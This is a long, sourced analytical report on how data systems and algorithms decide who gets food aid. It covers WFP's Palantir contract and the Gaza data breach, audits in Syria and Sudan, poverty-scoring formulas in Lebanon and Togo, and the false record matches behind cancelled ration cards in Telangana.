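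The practical case for renewal is that WFP was short of money and cutting staff, which made it a bad time to replace a system that planners use every day. But WFP could have written an exit strategy without leaving Palantir immediately, and it had seven years to do so.

The open letter's signatories want WFP to withdraw from the contract, commission an independent public review and set a timetable for replacing Palantir's software. They also point out that freedom of information laws, which have helped journalists uncover Palantir's contracts with governments, do not apply to the United Nations.

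### Whether recipients' data reach Palantir's software

Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, replied at a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information" went through the Palantir software. WFP management repeated this in a letter to all staff.

The critics' main evidence comes from WFP's own reporting. Tech for Bad found that it lists DOTS among the key digital applications used within the SCOPE "ecosystem", for "data reconciliation". Reconciliation means checking that two sets of records agree, such as food dispatched and food handed out. WFP could do this with totals alone. If a warehouse sent out 120 tonnes of wheat and SCOPE recorded 112 tonnes distributed, staff would know that eight tonnes were missing without seeing any recipient's name. Checking what each household received would require individual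 records.

The listing therefore suggests that the systems are connected, but it does not show what passes between them. WFP's own rules may not specify this either. In 2025 the Inspector General's auditors reviewed an extension of SCOPE that tracks food from the warehouse to the recipient. They found that WFP had not defined standard requirements for reconciliation or the minimum data needed.

Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the data as covering partners, suppliers, transporters and, "in aggregate form", beneficiaries. If that is right, the first half of Bauer's statement is too broad, since a count of recipients at each site is beneficiary data. The second half could still be true, because planning food deliveries requires such counts but no names.

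Counts can be sensitive too. In a war, the number of people collecting food at each site shows where displaced families have gone, and delivery records show which roads are open. The letter's signatories warn that such information could help someone restrict civilians' access to food, though they acknowledge there is no proof this has happened. They also cite a 2020 legal review that reportedly flagged contract language allowing Palantir to use data for "performance improvement". Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether that covers training commercial products or only routine maintenance.

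These facts explain why Bauer's assurance has not settled the matter, though they do not show that WFP gave Palantir anyone's name. WFP could answer much of the criticism by publishing the contract's data clauses and a list of the fields that pass between SCOPE and DOTS, neither of which would expose a recipient. Recipients have the least say, since a family that dislikes WFP's software supplier can hardly refuse to register with the agency that provides its food.

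### The Gaza breach

In May 2026 attackers obtained personal data from an application that people in Gaza used to register for WFP aid. UpGuard's *World Food Programme data breach exposes sensitive data of 600,000 households* dates the attack to 14 May and WFP's disclosure to 1 June, 18 days later. The data included names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations. Gaza has about two million people, so the 600,000 households affected are probably most of its families.

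The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026) reports WFP's statement that the attack had not affected SCOPE. WFP also said that the attack had nothing to do with Palantir's software, and Tech for Bad offers no evidence to the contrary. It criticizes WFP for declining to give technical details and for reopening the portal before an independent investigation had finished.

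The statement about SCOPE is important outside Gaza, because the system held 63.8 million identities according to a 2021 audit cited by The New Humanitarian. It is less reassuring for Gaza, because WFP was only planning to introduce SCOPE in the Palestinian territories in 2026, and the attackers breached a different system, which held the households' data.

Auditors warned WFP in 2022 that its Palestinian operation had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data, because it lacked the technical capacity. It is unclear whether that weakness led to the breach. In December 2025, after looking at nine country offices, the Inspector General's staff still found data protection inconsistent. WFP had also removed its regional data protection leads in that year's restructuring.

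### Eligibility, identity and complaints in Syria and Sudan

Errors in household records can also leave people without food, even without any attack. WFP's *Internal Audit of WFP Operations in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) shows how this can happen at each step between a funding cut and a family's ration.

WFP had been helping 5.5 million people a month in Syria. In 2024 it paused most emergency food aid for about three months and replaced it with a programme planned for one million, about a third of those in severe need. To decide how many people to help in each sub-district, staff compared the available resources with the number of severely food-insecure households across the country. The auditors found that this method could not keep up when displacement changed the number of households in need. Suppose there was enough aid for a third of severely food-insecure households. A sub-district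 with 3,000 of them on record would get aid for 1,000. If displaced families then doubled the true number to 6,000, only one household in six would get help until somebody updated the figures.

About 76 community committees were meant to help choose the households. The committees gave local people a direct say in who received food, which the ration optimizer does not. They also gave some residents power over their neighbours, and the auditors recorded allegations of bias and misuse of authority in choosing committee members.

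Scripts in the office's identity platform then scored households on criteria that staff could verify. Such formulas have their own problems, as the programmes in Lebanon and Togo show. In Syria, up to 10% of registered households turned out to be ineligible. The auditors gave no matching figure for eligible households that had been left out, which is harder to obtain because it requires looking for people who are not on the list.

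Families could appeal, which was a real safeguard because staff could consider things the scripts could not verify, such as a lost income. But the office did not systematically record these decisions in the platform and sometimes gave its reasons only in separate notes. As a result, a family that lost an appeal might have trouble showing why it lost, and the office could not easily check whether it was treating similar families alike.

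Record matching also caused delays. The platform looked for duplicate households by comparing biographic details, but two families can have similar details, so matches had to be checked. More than 900 cases were waiting, 791 of them for field checks by partner organizations, and the average wait was between 255 and 400 days. Some flagged households stayed on the food distribution lists, but the auditors warned that the backlog increased the risk of wrongly excluding households.

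The office also compared its distribution lists with records of who had collected food. It found no collection for 15,812 households, or 19% of those enrolled. Some of these households may not have existed, and others may have been unable to reach the distribution point. The office also noted that staff had created some lists and later deleted them. Treating every missing collection as fraud would risk removing people who had already missed their food.

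The hotline was supposed to catch such mistakes. In north-eastern Syria, monthly calls fell from nearly 2,000 in October 2024 to almost none in June 2025, mainly because the area lacked Syrian network coverage. Calls nationwide fell from 8,567 to 6,952, a smaller drop than in the north-east, so calls from the rest of the country must have increased slightly. A manager who saw only the national total could have thought that people were having fewer problems.

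Partner organizations also ran help desks but did not systematically pass complaints to WFP. An earlier audit, published in February 2024, had reported both this problem and the poor coverage in the north-east.

The situation in Sudan was worse, partly because of the war. Fighting had forced WFP out of its main offices, and six of its staff had been killed. WFP's *Internal Audit of WFP Emergency Operations in Sudan* (2025), which covers June 2023 to December 2024, rates the operation as needing "major improvement". More than 3,700 high-priority complaints were unresolved, which the auditors blamed on weak case management and unclear responsibility. Relatively few recipients knew how to complain. The auditors also asked for improvements in targeting and identity management, but gave these lower priority than the complaint system.

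Another finding was that WFP had hired a vendor, without competitive bidding, to supply food through shops that accepted vouchers. Nobody controlled the prices, and suppliers charged up to 270% above market rates, so recipients got less food. At the highest prices, a voucher would buy little more than a quarter of what it should. People in the shops could have noticed this long before an auditor did, and a good complaint system might have caught it.

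### What each body can compel

A recipient who thinks WFP has made a mistake can call a hotline, go to a help desk or, in Syria, ask for a review of the household's case. None of these can force WFP to change a decision. When the auditors visited Syria, WFP's office there had not set time limits for resolving suspected duplicates, though it agreed to do so by April 2026. Recipients can rarely sue, since the United Nations is generally immune from suits in national courts.

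WFP's 2025 audits describe complaint channels in many countries as underused and poorly connected to management decisions, with large backlogs in places such as Haiti and Yemen. Better examples include Lebanon, which used national call centres, and Yemen, which had a backlog but kept several channels open despite the war.

The Inspector General can investigate misconduct, but a wrong eligibility decision usually isn't misconduct. In 2025 the investigators closed 1,250 allegations at the first stage without referring them to anyone. One reason they list is that the relevant WFP office was already handling the matter as a programme issue. If a family complains about eligibility, that may be the same office that turned the family down. The cases they did investigate took them or their partners almost 16 months on average.

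Auditors are better placed to find a fault that affects thousands of households. They can examine records that outsiders never see, and managers usually agree to fix problems by a set date. But auditors can't make the fixes themselves, and at the end of 2025, 181 agreed actions were overdue, 40% more than a year earlier. Of those, 88 were high risk.

The Inspector General's office also has fewer people to do the work. In 2025 it cut its budget by 8.6%, or $1.79 million, and froze 11 of its 92 posts, which WFP planned to abolish in 2026. As a result, the estimated time between audits rose to 3.1 years for high-risk entities, 7.9 years for moderate-risk ones and 13.7 years for low-risk ones. Eighteen country offices had gone more than ten years without an audit. Concentrating on the riskiest operations makes sense, but if a low-risk programme wrongly leaves out a child, more than a decade could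 pass before the next audit.

The Inspector General reports to the Executive Director, who also approves the audit plan. In 2025 the Inspector General's office postponed one audit at management's request, to avoid disrupting the restructuring. It told the Executive Board about the postponement, and the Inspector General confirmed that the office had enough independence.

The Board, made up of member states, approves the Inspector General's charter and the policy under which WFP publishes its audit reports, with some exceptions. The Board could press management to publish the Palantir contract or write an exit strategy, and its members were copied on the open letter. However, in the draft decision on the Inspector General's 2025 report, the Board only "takes note" of the report and "expects WFP to address the issues", without naming an issue or a deadline. Recipients have no seats, so a Sudanese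 family would have to rely on governments, including one fighting in the war, to speak for it.

Donors have the most direct power because WFP depends on their money. They can write audit rights into their agreements, and in 2025 the Inspector General's office helped negotiate such clauses with 20 funders. A large donor could make its next contribution conditional on an exit strategy or a deadline for answering complaints.

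Donors also have a reason to care about theft and ineligible recipients, which waste their money, but they lose nothing when WFP turns away an eligible family. The Inspector General's annual report lists the money at stake in proven cases of misconduct, a total of $1.9 million, down to a single theft of $37.55, but doesn't count the eligible families refused food.

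## Scoring households for aid in Lebanon and Togo

WFP's auditors in Syria could not say how many eligible households the agency had missed. Better estimates exist for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, where WFP and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, have used a proxy means test since 2016 to decide who gets monthly cash. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version, which guided more than $380 million of aid a year. Three of its authors worked for UNHCR.

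### From a survey to a cut-off

Nobody knew how much each of nearly a million registered refugees spent, and visiting them all would have been slow and expensive, so the agencies surveyed a sample. In April and May 2018, interviewers recorded the spending of 4,364 households across Lebanon's 26 districts. Median spending was $87 per person per month.

The researchers then linked each surveyed household to its UNHCR registration record and fitted a formula that predicts spending from the record. The candidate traits included household size, the members' ages and education, the sex of the household head, disabilities, former occupations, the family's home region in Syria and its district in Lebanon. Some medical and family details were also candidates, but the researchers don't disclose them. The formula has the form

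log(spending per person) = *p*₀ + *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a trait and each *p* is a coefficient, the number that sets how far the trait moves the prediction. The researchers chose the coefficients with lasso, a kind of linear regression that limits their total size and sets many of them to zero. This makes the formula less likely to fit accidents of the sample.

Once the formula was fitted, the agencies could score every household in the database without visiting anyone. They set the cut-off at $87 per person per month, the Lebanese government's estimate of what a typical family needed to subsist.

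Because the formula predicts a logarithm, each trait multiplies the predicted dollar amount. In an invented example, the prediction is $160 for a person living alone, and each additional member lowers it by 12%. A family of five then scores $96 and gets nothing, while a family of six scores $84 and qualifies. If the sixth member is a baby whom UNHCR has not yet registered, the family is scored as five people and gets nothing.

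The real scores followed a similar pattern. Households near the bottom of the ranking averaged 5.5 members, only a tenth of them working-age men. Households near the top averaged 2.2 members, almost half of them working-age men.

The formula rejected 27% of the households below the spending cut-off (exclusion errors), and 31% of the households it accepted were above it (inclusion errors). Of 1,000 households, about 520 should qualify. The agencies would refuse about 140 of these and accept about 550 households in total, including 170 that spent too much to qualify. To check these figures, interviewers visited 521 households that had not been in the original survey, and both error rates were 29–30%.

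A more flexible machine-learning method, the random forest, reduced exclusion errors to 23% but raised inclusion errors to 39%. With a short survey of every household's possessions and housing, the errors would have been 24% and 29%. At $25 a visit, that survey would have cost about $5 million, enough to support another 2,300 families for a year. Altındağ and colleagues calculate that the survey would have saved roughly the same number of families from wrongful exclusion. They also found that most of the gap in accuracy between the registration records and the survey would have closed if the records had included the type of housing a family lived in, such as a tent, an apartment or a garage.

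### Who the Lebanon formula missed

These error rates are calculated using spending as the measure of need, so a family that borrows to buy food can look better off than it is. O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon* that earlier versions of the formula also underestimated poverty among small households, families with elderly members and people in cities. The formula made no allowance for higher living costs in Beirut. The agencies tested or adopted several corrections, including district quotas. Another was to count people as able to work only up to age 50, instead of 65, because refugees' health tends to decline early.

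Out-of-date records were another problem. One person told the evaluators that only 58% of the registration data was valid in 2022, and some children had waited more than three years for registration. The consultants who updated the formula modelled the effect of outdated data and concluded that it was not a substantial risk. Many other interviewees disagreed. UNHCR brought in 71 temporary staff that year to clear the backlog, but families still had little reason to report a change, such as a recovery from illness, that might end their aid.

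Lebanon's economic collapse made the cut-off less useful. By 2020 almost 90% of refugees lived in extreme poverty, so nearly everyone fell below it and a household's position in the ranking decided whether it got help. A difference of a few per cent in predicted spending could determine whether a family received a full package or only food assistance. In June 2022, 264,000 households qualified for general cash assistance and 176,000 received it. The agencies had classed the other 88,000 as severely vulnerable but left them out because money had run out, not because of an error in the formula.

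### What refugees knew and how they could appeal

The agencies texted each family the result, but not the method or the traits used to reach it. *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP) Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (Smith, 2019) describes focus groups in which participants unanimously said they did not know why they had been included or dropped. Some people had taken on debts they couldn't repay when their aid unexpectedly ended. Later messages did give a reason. Syria Direct (2022) reported that in November 2022 a refugee in the town of Arsal learned by text that his family would lose its WFP cash in January because of budget constraints. This reason didn't explain why WFP had chosen to cut his family's aid rather than another's.

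The agencies kept the formula confidential because they feared that families would falsify information or even have more children to qualify. Families do have an incentive to do so, since household size affects the score. But O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that the traits come from registration records, and UNHCR can check any change a family asks for. The agencies could also have named the main traits without publishing the coefficients. When staff tried to explain the system, they told refugees that a computer made the decisions with a mathematical formula and no human element, although people had chosen the cut-off, the traits and the budget.

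Refugees could appeal once a year, but the first appeals process, in 2018–19, did little to correct the formula. Some 90,000 households complained and about 3,000 got their aid back, all of them households the formula had already classed as severely vulnerable. The agencies later redesigned the appeals process around 18 household profiles that the formula tended to miss. In 2021, 92,479 households appealed and about 10,000 got their aid back. The agencies did not show the profiles even to the evaluators, and unsuccessful families received no answer.

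In 2026 the agencies stopped taking appeals. For the June to August cycle, they used the formula and also considered whether a family lived in an area badly affected by the recent conflict and whether it faced high protection risks. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* explains that the cycle was short and that the agencies had committed all available funds from the start. The next cycle runs for eight months, from November 2026 to June 2027. UNHCR's *Cash Assistance* again rules out appeals, though the agencies may add particularly vulnerable families if more money arrives.

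There is a reasonable case for not allowing appeals, since holding money back for successful ones means paying fewer families at the beginning, and most appeals fail. But the 2021 process found about 10,000 households that matched profiles the formula was known to miss. Without appeals, such a family depends on the agencies to notice it.

### Phone records in Togo

Togo's government had no registry of poor households when the COVID-19 lockdowns began. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme that people joined by mobile phone. It first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by the occupations listed in the voter register. The government openly gave women slightly more weight, paying them $22.50 a month and men $20.

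For a later phase, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped choose both the places and the people, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). A machine-learning model had estimated the wealth of each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square from satellite images. To find the poorest cantons, the researchers averaged these estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people.

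The second step is like the Lebanon formula, but with phone use in place of family traits. In September 2020, interviewers surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone. The researchers matched their answers to records from Togo's two mobile networks, which showed whom people called and when, which cell towers they used, and how much mobile data and mobile money they used. The researchers calculated roughly a thousand measures per person from these records, trained a gradient boosting model on the sample, and used it to score the other subscribers. The survey respondents had agreed to the use of their records, but the researchers scored everyone on the networks.

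The budget covered 29% of people registered in the eligible cantons. The table shows each method's exclusion error, here the share of the poorest 29% that it would miss if it selected 29% of people. Choosing at random would miss about 70%.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
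| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Registry with an index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Registry with a ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Registry with a proxy means test | No data | 37% |

Phone scoring therefore reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with geographic targeting, depending on the setting (a fall from 67% to 53% is a 21% reduction). Compared with a full social registry, it increased them by 9–35%. Togo had no such registry, and a real one would lose accuracy as it aged, so the 37% is a best case. The government's practical choice was between phone records and cruder rules, and phone records were better, though they still missed more than half of the poorest people.

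The 53% figure also depends on a formula, the proxy means test. The researchers used it to define the poorest people in the 100 cantons because the phone survey couldn't collect full spending data. The test explained about 48% of the variation in spending nationally. A version built only for rural areas explained 17%. If the test wrongly classed a poor person as comfortable and the phone model also excluded them, that would not count as an exclusion error.

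Much of the phone model's predictive power came from location. A version that used only the places where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full model. The additional measures helped, but a subscriber who was refused aid would find it hard to learn which of a thousand measures had affected the decision.

People without phones had no score. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Applicants also needed a voter registration and a SIM card with recent activity, and 27% of registrations could not be matched to a phone record. Registering required basic reading skills and took an average of four attempts. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 72% succeeded.

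The researchers tested whether the model treated groups unequally and found that it was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men. But the test used only households with phone numbers that matched the network records, so it could not detect unfairness to the rural women who had no phone.

### Whose definition of need

In both countries, officials and researchers defined poverty as low spending, or as something that predicts it. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested an alternative in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials used a formula based on possessions to choose households. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

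The community and hybrid methods were somewhat worse than the formula at finding people who lived on less than $2 a day. Favouritism by local elites did not explain the difference. Villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty, and they were more satisfied when they did the ranking themselves. Altındağ and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that community targeting is no more accurate than a formula, though it may please recipients more. But accuracy here means agreement with spending figures, which the formula was designed to predict. If villagers put a widow with no relatives ahead of a slightly poorer family with several working sons, that would count as an error.

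Refugees in Lebanon also disagreed with the ranking. They considered almost every family severely vulnerable and asked the agencies to help more people, even if that meant smaller payments. UNHCR widened its coverage in 2021–22. When the formula's consultants asked refugees whether everyone should have equal access to food assistance, all agreed, but most added that this shouldn't reduce their own assistance.

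A large experiment with Lebanese citizens shows how much the definition of vulnerability matters to individual families. In 2024 WFP had to cut the number of Lebanese households receiving food parcels from 58,501 to 25,160. In *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026) randomly divided the households into four groups and applied a different rule to each. Three rules were proxy means tests, one predicting spending, one food consumption and one a combined measure of food insecurity. The fourth scored households on a checklist of criteria chosen by experts. Each rule kept the 43% of households it ranked as most vulnerable.

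Sixty-one percent of the households would have kept their food under at least one rule and lost it under at least one other. Yet average food security and well-being were similar in all four groups. Each group received the same number of parcels, so the average may hardly change if one family eats less and another eats more.

The checklist also dropped more households with few possessions than the three formulas did, and more of the families it dropped appealed. Appeals gave some indication of need. Dropped families that the three formulas would have kept were more likely to appeal (62%) than those that no rule would have kept (50%). Baliki and colleagues recommend combining methods and giving priority to households that several of them select.

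Losing the parcels left households eating less well, relying more on borrowing and reporting lower mental well-being six months later. Some effects lasted at least a year, and the most vulnerable families suffered most. WFP gave 960 households six months' notice and kept assisting them until then, but they ended up no better off than households given the usual one month's notice, probably because they had little to save.

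### Inferring weights from past choices

Officials seldom write down how much one family's gain counts against another's. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) presents a way to infer this from a programme's decisions. The method first estimates how much different households gain from the programme, using a causal forest, a machine-learning technique for finding how an effect varies from person to person. A regression then finds the weights that best fit the programme's ranking of households.

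Suppose a cash payment raises a remote family's food spending by $40 a month and a town family's by $60. A programme that valued a dollar of food equally for both families would rank the town family first. If it ranks them equally instead, it has acted as though $40 of food for the remote family were worth $60 of food for the town family, which gives the remote family 1.5 times the town family's weight.

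The same reasoning can show how the programme values different outcomes in dollars. If it ranks a child who gains $40 of food equally with a similar child who gains $20 of food and a tenth of a year of schooling, it values that schooling at $20. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight apply the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on conditions such as school attendance. They also simulate whom it would have chosen if its designers had valued health and education differently or had given every household equal weight.

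The inferred weights depend on how accurately the gains are estimated. If the remote family actually gains $60, its weight falls from 1.5 to 1 and the apparent preference disappears. The weights also don't explain why officials ranked households as they did, since the ranking may reflect a mistake or a convenient rule. Still, they give critics something specific to dispute, unlike a confidential formula.

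### Forecasting hunger in Somalia

WFP also has to choose between districts. Its HungerMap Live, a public map launched in 2020, covers more than 90 countries and combines data on food insecurity, weather, prices and other conditions. The first version used AI to estimate hunger in countries with too little data. A second version, released in April 2026, also predicts where hunger will get worse. The map scores places, so a family in a district that the forecast ranks too low has no individual decision to appeal.

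allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) describes how WFP staff used the map to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district north-west of Mogadishu. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in Somalia, credited the map with warning the agency before children's malnutrition led to displacement or death. The warning may well have helped, but dangerously malnourished children were already filling the district's medical centres. Without a comparison with similar districts, it is hard to know how much the map changed.

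WFP reaches only one in ten Somalis in need, so moving one place up the list usually means less food for another. Renk said AI helps the agency prioritize but "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable". The map can't replace assessments on the ground.

The forecasts also depend on those assessments. A model can use new rainfall and price data every day, but it needs surveys to link rain and prices to what people eat. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10–14%, which cancelled most of the advantage over geographic targeting. These figures come from phone records in one country and can't be applied directly to Somalia, but forecasts there have the same problem with old data.

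Suppose a model learned from surveys that a 20% rise in the price of sorghum makes one family in ten skip meals. Then relatives abroad stop sending money, and the same rise makes one family in three skip meals. If the surveys have stopped, the model will keep predicting one in ten. The map will still change with every new price, so it will look up to date. WFP could find the mistake by surveying a few hundred families, but it would have to pay for the survey when it is already short of money for food.

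## Ration cards cancelled by computer in Telangana

The formulas in Lebanon and Togo estimated how poor people were. The government of Telangana, a state in southern India, instead matches records to look for anything that disqualifies a household from subsidized food, such as a car or a government job. Its system, Samagra Vedika, has linked families that own no car to cars belonging to other people.

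An Indian ration card entitles a household to cheap or free grain from a licensed local shop. The poorest households get 35 kilograms a month, and other cardholders get 5 kilograms per person (Deccan Herald, 2025). Telangana gives 6 kilograms of free rice per person (South First, *CM Revanth Reddy to launch statewide ration card distribution on 14 July*, 2025). A family of four therefore gets 24 kilograms, which would cost about 960 rupees ($11.50) at a market price of 40 rupees a kilogram.

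To qualify for a ration card in Telangana, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, and no member may have a regular job. These criteria are the state's preferences about who should get cheap food. The matching system adds another by setting how similar two records must be to count as belonging to the same person.

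### How the matching works

Posidex Technologies, a private company, built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, the state capital. Officials began testing it on ration cards the same year and were using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The system combines up to 30 government databases, including records of vehicles, property, electricity connections and pensions.

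Clerks spelled names and addresses differently in each database, so the program can't just look for identical entries. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual method, called entity resolution. The program first cleans the data, then groups records that could plausibly belong together, because Telangana's more than 380 million records form about 72 quadrillion possible pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Within each group, the program compares details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and a machine-learning model scores how likely each pair is to be the same person. The program treats pairs that score above a threshold as matches and combines them into one profile. Amnesty could not obtain the code or documentation, so it is unclear exactly how Samagra Vedika carries out each step.

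The eligibility check that follows needs no machine learning. If anything in the profile breaks a rule, the system marks the household ineligible. One wrong record is therefore enough to disqualify a household, whereas one wrong trait in a poverty formula shifts the score and may not change the outcome. Every extra database adds another chance of error. If ten independent checks each had a 1% chance of attaching a stranger's record, almost 10% of eligible households would fail at least one.

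### A car in the wrong file

Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad. The computer system Samagra Vedika wrongly matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and so classed him and his wife, Bismillah Bee, and their family as too well off for subsidised rice.

The real score for that match isn't public. In a made-up example, identical records score 100 and this pair scores 82. With a threshold of 80, the program treats the car as Syed Ali's, and his family gets no rice. Raising the threshold to 85 gets the family its rice, but the program then also misses a real car owner whose middle name is absent from the ration database. Setting the threshold means deciding how many eligible families to turn away to catch one more car owner.

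Officials cancelled Bee's card in 2016, left her application for a new one waiting for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. The false match explains the rejection, but it isn't clear whether it also caused the cancellation. ASEEM, a Hyderabad non-profit, helped Bee by tracing the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials then accepted that the algorithm was wrong, but refused Bee again, saying her family's income was too high. Pulitzer Center's investigation found that this was also untrue. By then Bee was a widow in her sixties who peeled garlic for a living, and the state's rules make special provision for poor widows and older people. In January 2024, more than seven years after losing her card, she was still waiting for a new one.

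Another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, applied in 2018, and officials rejected her in 2021 for the same reason. Her family has no car, and polio left her husband unable to drive one. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible, but she would have to wait until the state next issued cards.

### How many cards the system cancelled

The most detailed figures come from an affidavit that Telangana's civil supplies department, which runs the ration system, filed in June 2020. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) reports the affidavit's total of 1,861,171 cards cancelled since 2014.

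| Year | Cards cancelled |
|---|---|
| 2014 | about 1,171,000 |
| 2016 | about 521,000 |
| 2019 | 40,684 |
| All other years | about 128,000 |

Later totals are higher. The Supreme Court put the number at 1.9 million, Deccan Herald at 2.1 million and Bar and Bench at 2.2 million.

Almost two-thirds of the cancellations in the affidavit date from 2014, two years before Samagra Vedika existed. Telangana had just become a state and was replacing its old ration cards. It was also removing duplicates using Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph.

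Samagra Vedika could therefore have affected at most 690,000 of the cancelled cards, and the real number must be lower. The central government issued its own directives on cancelling cards in 2016, the year with the most cancellations after 2014. The department also used 17 tests, which covered deaths, migration, invalid Aadhaar numbers and government jobs as well as cars. The totals do not show how many families lost their cards because of a false match.

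The two best-documented false matches don't appear in these totals, because they led officials to reject new applications. The state rejected 142,086 applications between 2014 and 2019. It had another 497,000 pending in June 2021, when it began to process them, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021).

### Cancellation without notice

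Many families learned they had lost their card when they went to collect food. An official in the civil supplies department admitted to The Caravan that the law required a notice to each family, but said this was "not practical" with so many cancellations. The official added that families who complained could get a new card if their case was genuine. At least one family named in court got a new card.

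A notice would have given families a chance to correct mistakes unrelated to record matching. The department says it cancelled Fatima Begum's card in 2016 because she had not collected rations for six months, which it took as proof that she didn't need them. Her son told The Caravan that the family had tried to collect food, but the shop's machine did not recognize their fingerprints. The department replied that every shop had an iris scanner as a backup, but her son said theirs had none. He also said the machine first failed in 2019, three years after the department says it cancelled the card. If the department had written to the family in 2016, they could have sorted out the facts then.

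In May 2020 the High Court ordered the department to restore cards it had cancelled without notice. By August, Begum's family still had no card. The following March, the court dismissed the case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended.

### The Supreme Court's recheck

S. Q. Masood, the ASEEM activist who had brought the case, appealed. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered Telangana to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under the 2016 directives, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The court also told the state's most senior official to explain what checks, if any, had come before the cancellations. The judges told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification," according to Chowdhury (2022) in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*.

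The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. At Telangana's current average of 3.2 people per card, the approved applications would cover about 50,000 people. If officials approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would reach about 37,000 cards.

The court had ordered officials to check all the cards, but these results cover only people who applied. If each application was for one card, no one applied for about three-quarters of the 1.9 million cards. Some of those cards were duplicates or belonged to people who had died, and some families knew they did not qualify. Others may have moved away, given up or never heard about the recheck. The rate for people who did not apply could therefore be higher or lower than 7.5%.

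The figure isn't Samagra Vedika's error rate either, because it includes cards cancelled for other reasons, and a family that qualified in 2022 may have been too well off when it lost its card. But a family in Bismillah Bee's position, refused for a second wrong reason after officials admitted the first was wrong, would count as correctly rejected.

Other systems have done much worse. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes how a family database in the northern state of Haryana marked living pensioners as dead. According to The Reporters' Collective, Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed using the database had been eligible.

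### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, told the investigators that the old in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque, open to misuse and a source of corruption. He described Samagra Vedika as transparent and accountable.

The complaint about the old system has substance, since governments in India have repeatedly found officials diverting subsidies and applicants lying to get them. A matching program also cannot take a bribe to overlook an applicant's car, as an official can.

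The procedure still required a physical check, and officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. But officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that they reject anyone the algorithm marks as rich, because they believe people hide their wealth. Bee says nobody visited her home. Masood said local officials used to be able to explain a refusal, but now they "just don't know".

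The system didn't remove middlemen either. Divij Joshi, a lawyer who worked on the investigation, told Rebelo that recipients now also depend on enrolment agents and service-centre staff. Some of the old corruption continues. Maher Bee buys ration rice from dealers who have siphoned it off, paying 10 rupees a kilogram instead of 3.

The claim of transparency is even weaker, because the IT department refused to release the source code or the data formats, saying Posidex had rights over them. Officials showed a reporter a fast slide presentation but did not let her record or copy it. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, she also says she never received files that an appeal authority had ordered released.

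Ranjan's evidence for accuracy covers inclusion errors but not exclusion errors. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. If 100 of 1,000 applications were spurious, a system that caught 95 of them would achieve that rate whether it wrongly rejected 10 or 200 of the 900 genuine ones.

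The state had also said that it attached a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. The Pulitzer Center's investigation treats the 7.5% from the recheck as proof that the true rate is much higher, but the two percentages measure different things. A fair test would be to visit a random sample of the households that the system had marked as ineligible. Ranjan said departments had checked samples and found very high accuracy, but the state has not published the results.

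He also said that the investigation had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded. By then the state's own recheck had approved 15,471.

### Posidex and the failed audit

Posidex advertises that its technology can save a state "a few hundred crores" a year by finding leakages (100 crore rupees is about $12 million). Amnesty argues that this creates an incentive to find a lot of fraud, which means accepting more false matches. When Telangana presented Samagra Vedika to the World Bank, it listed financial savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. That doesn't show that anyone set the threshold too low, and it isn't known whether Posidex or the state chose it.

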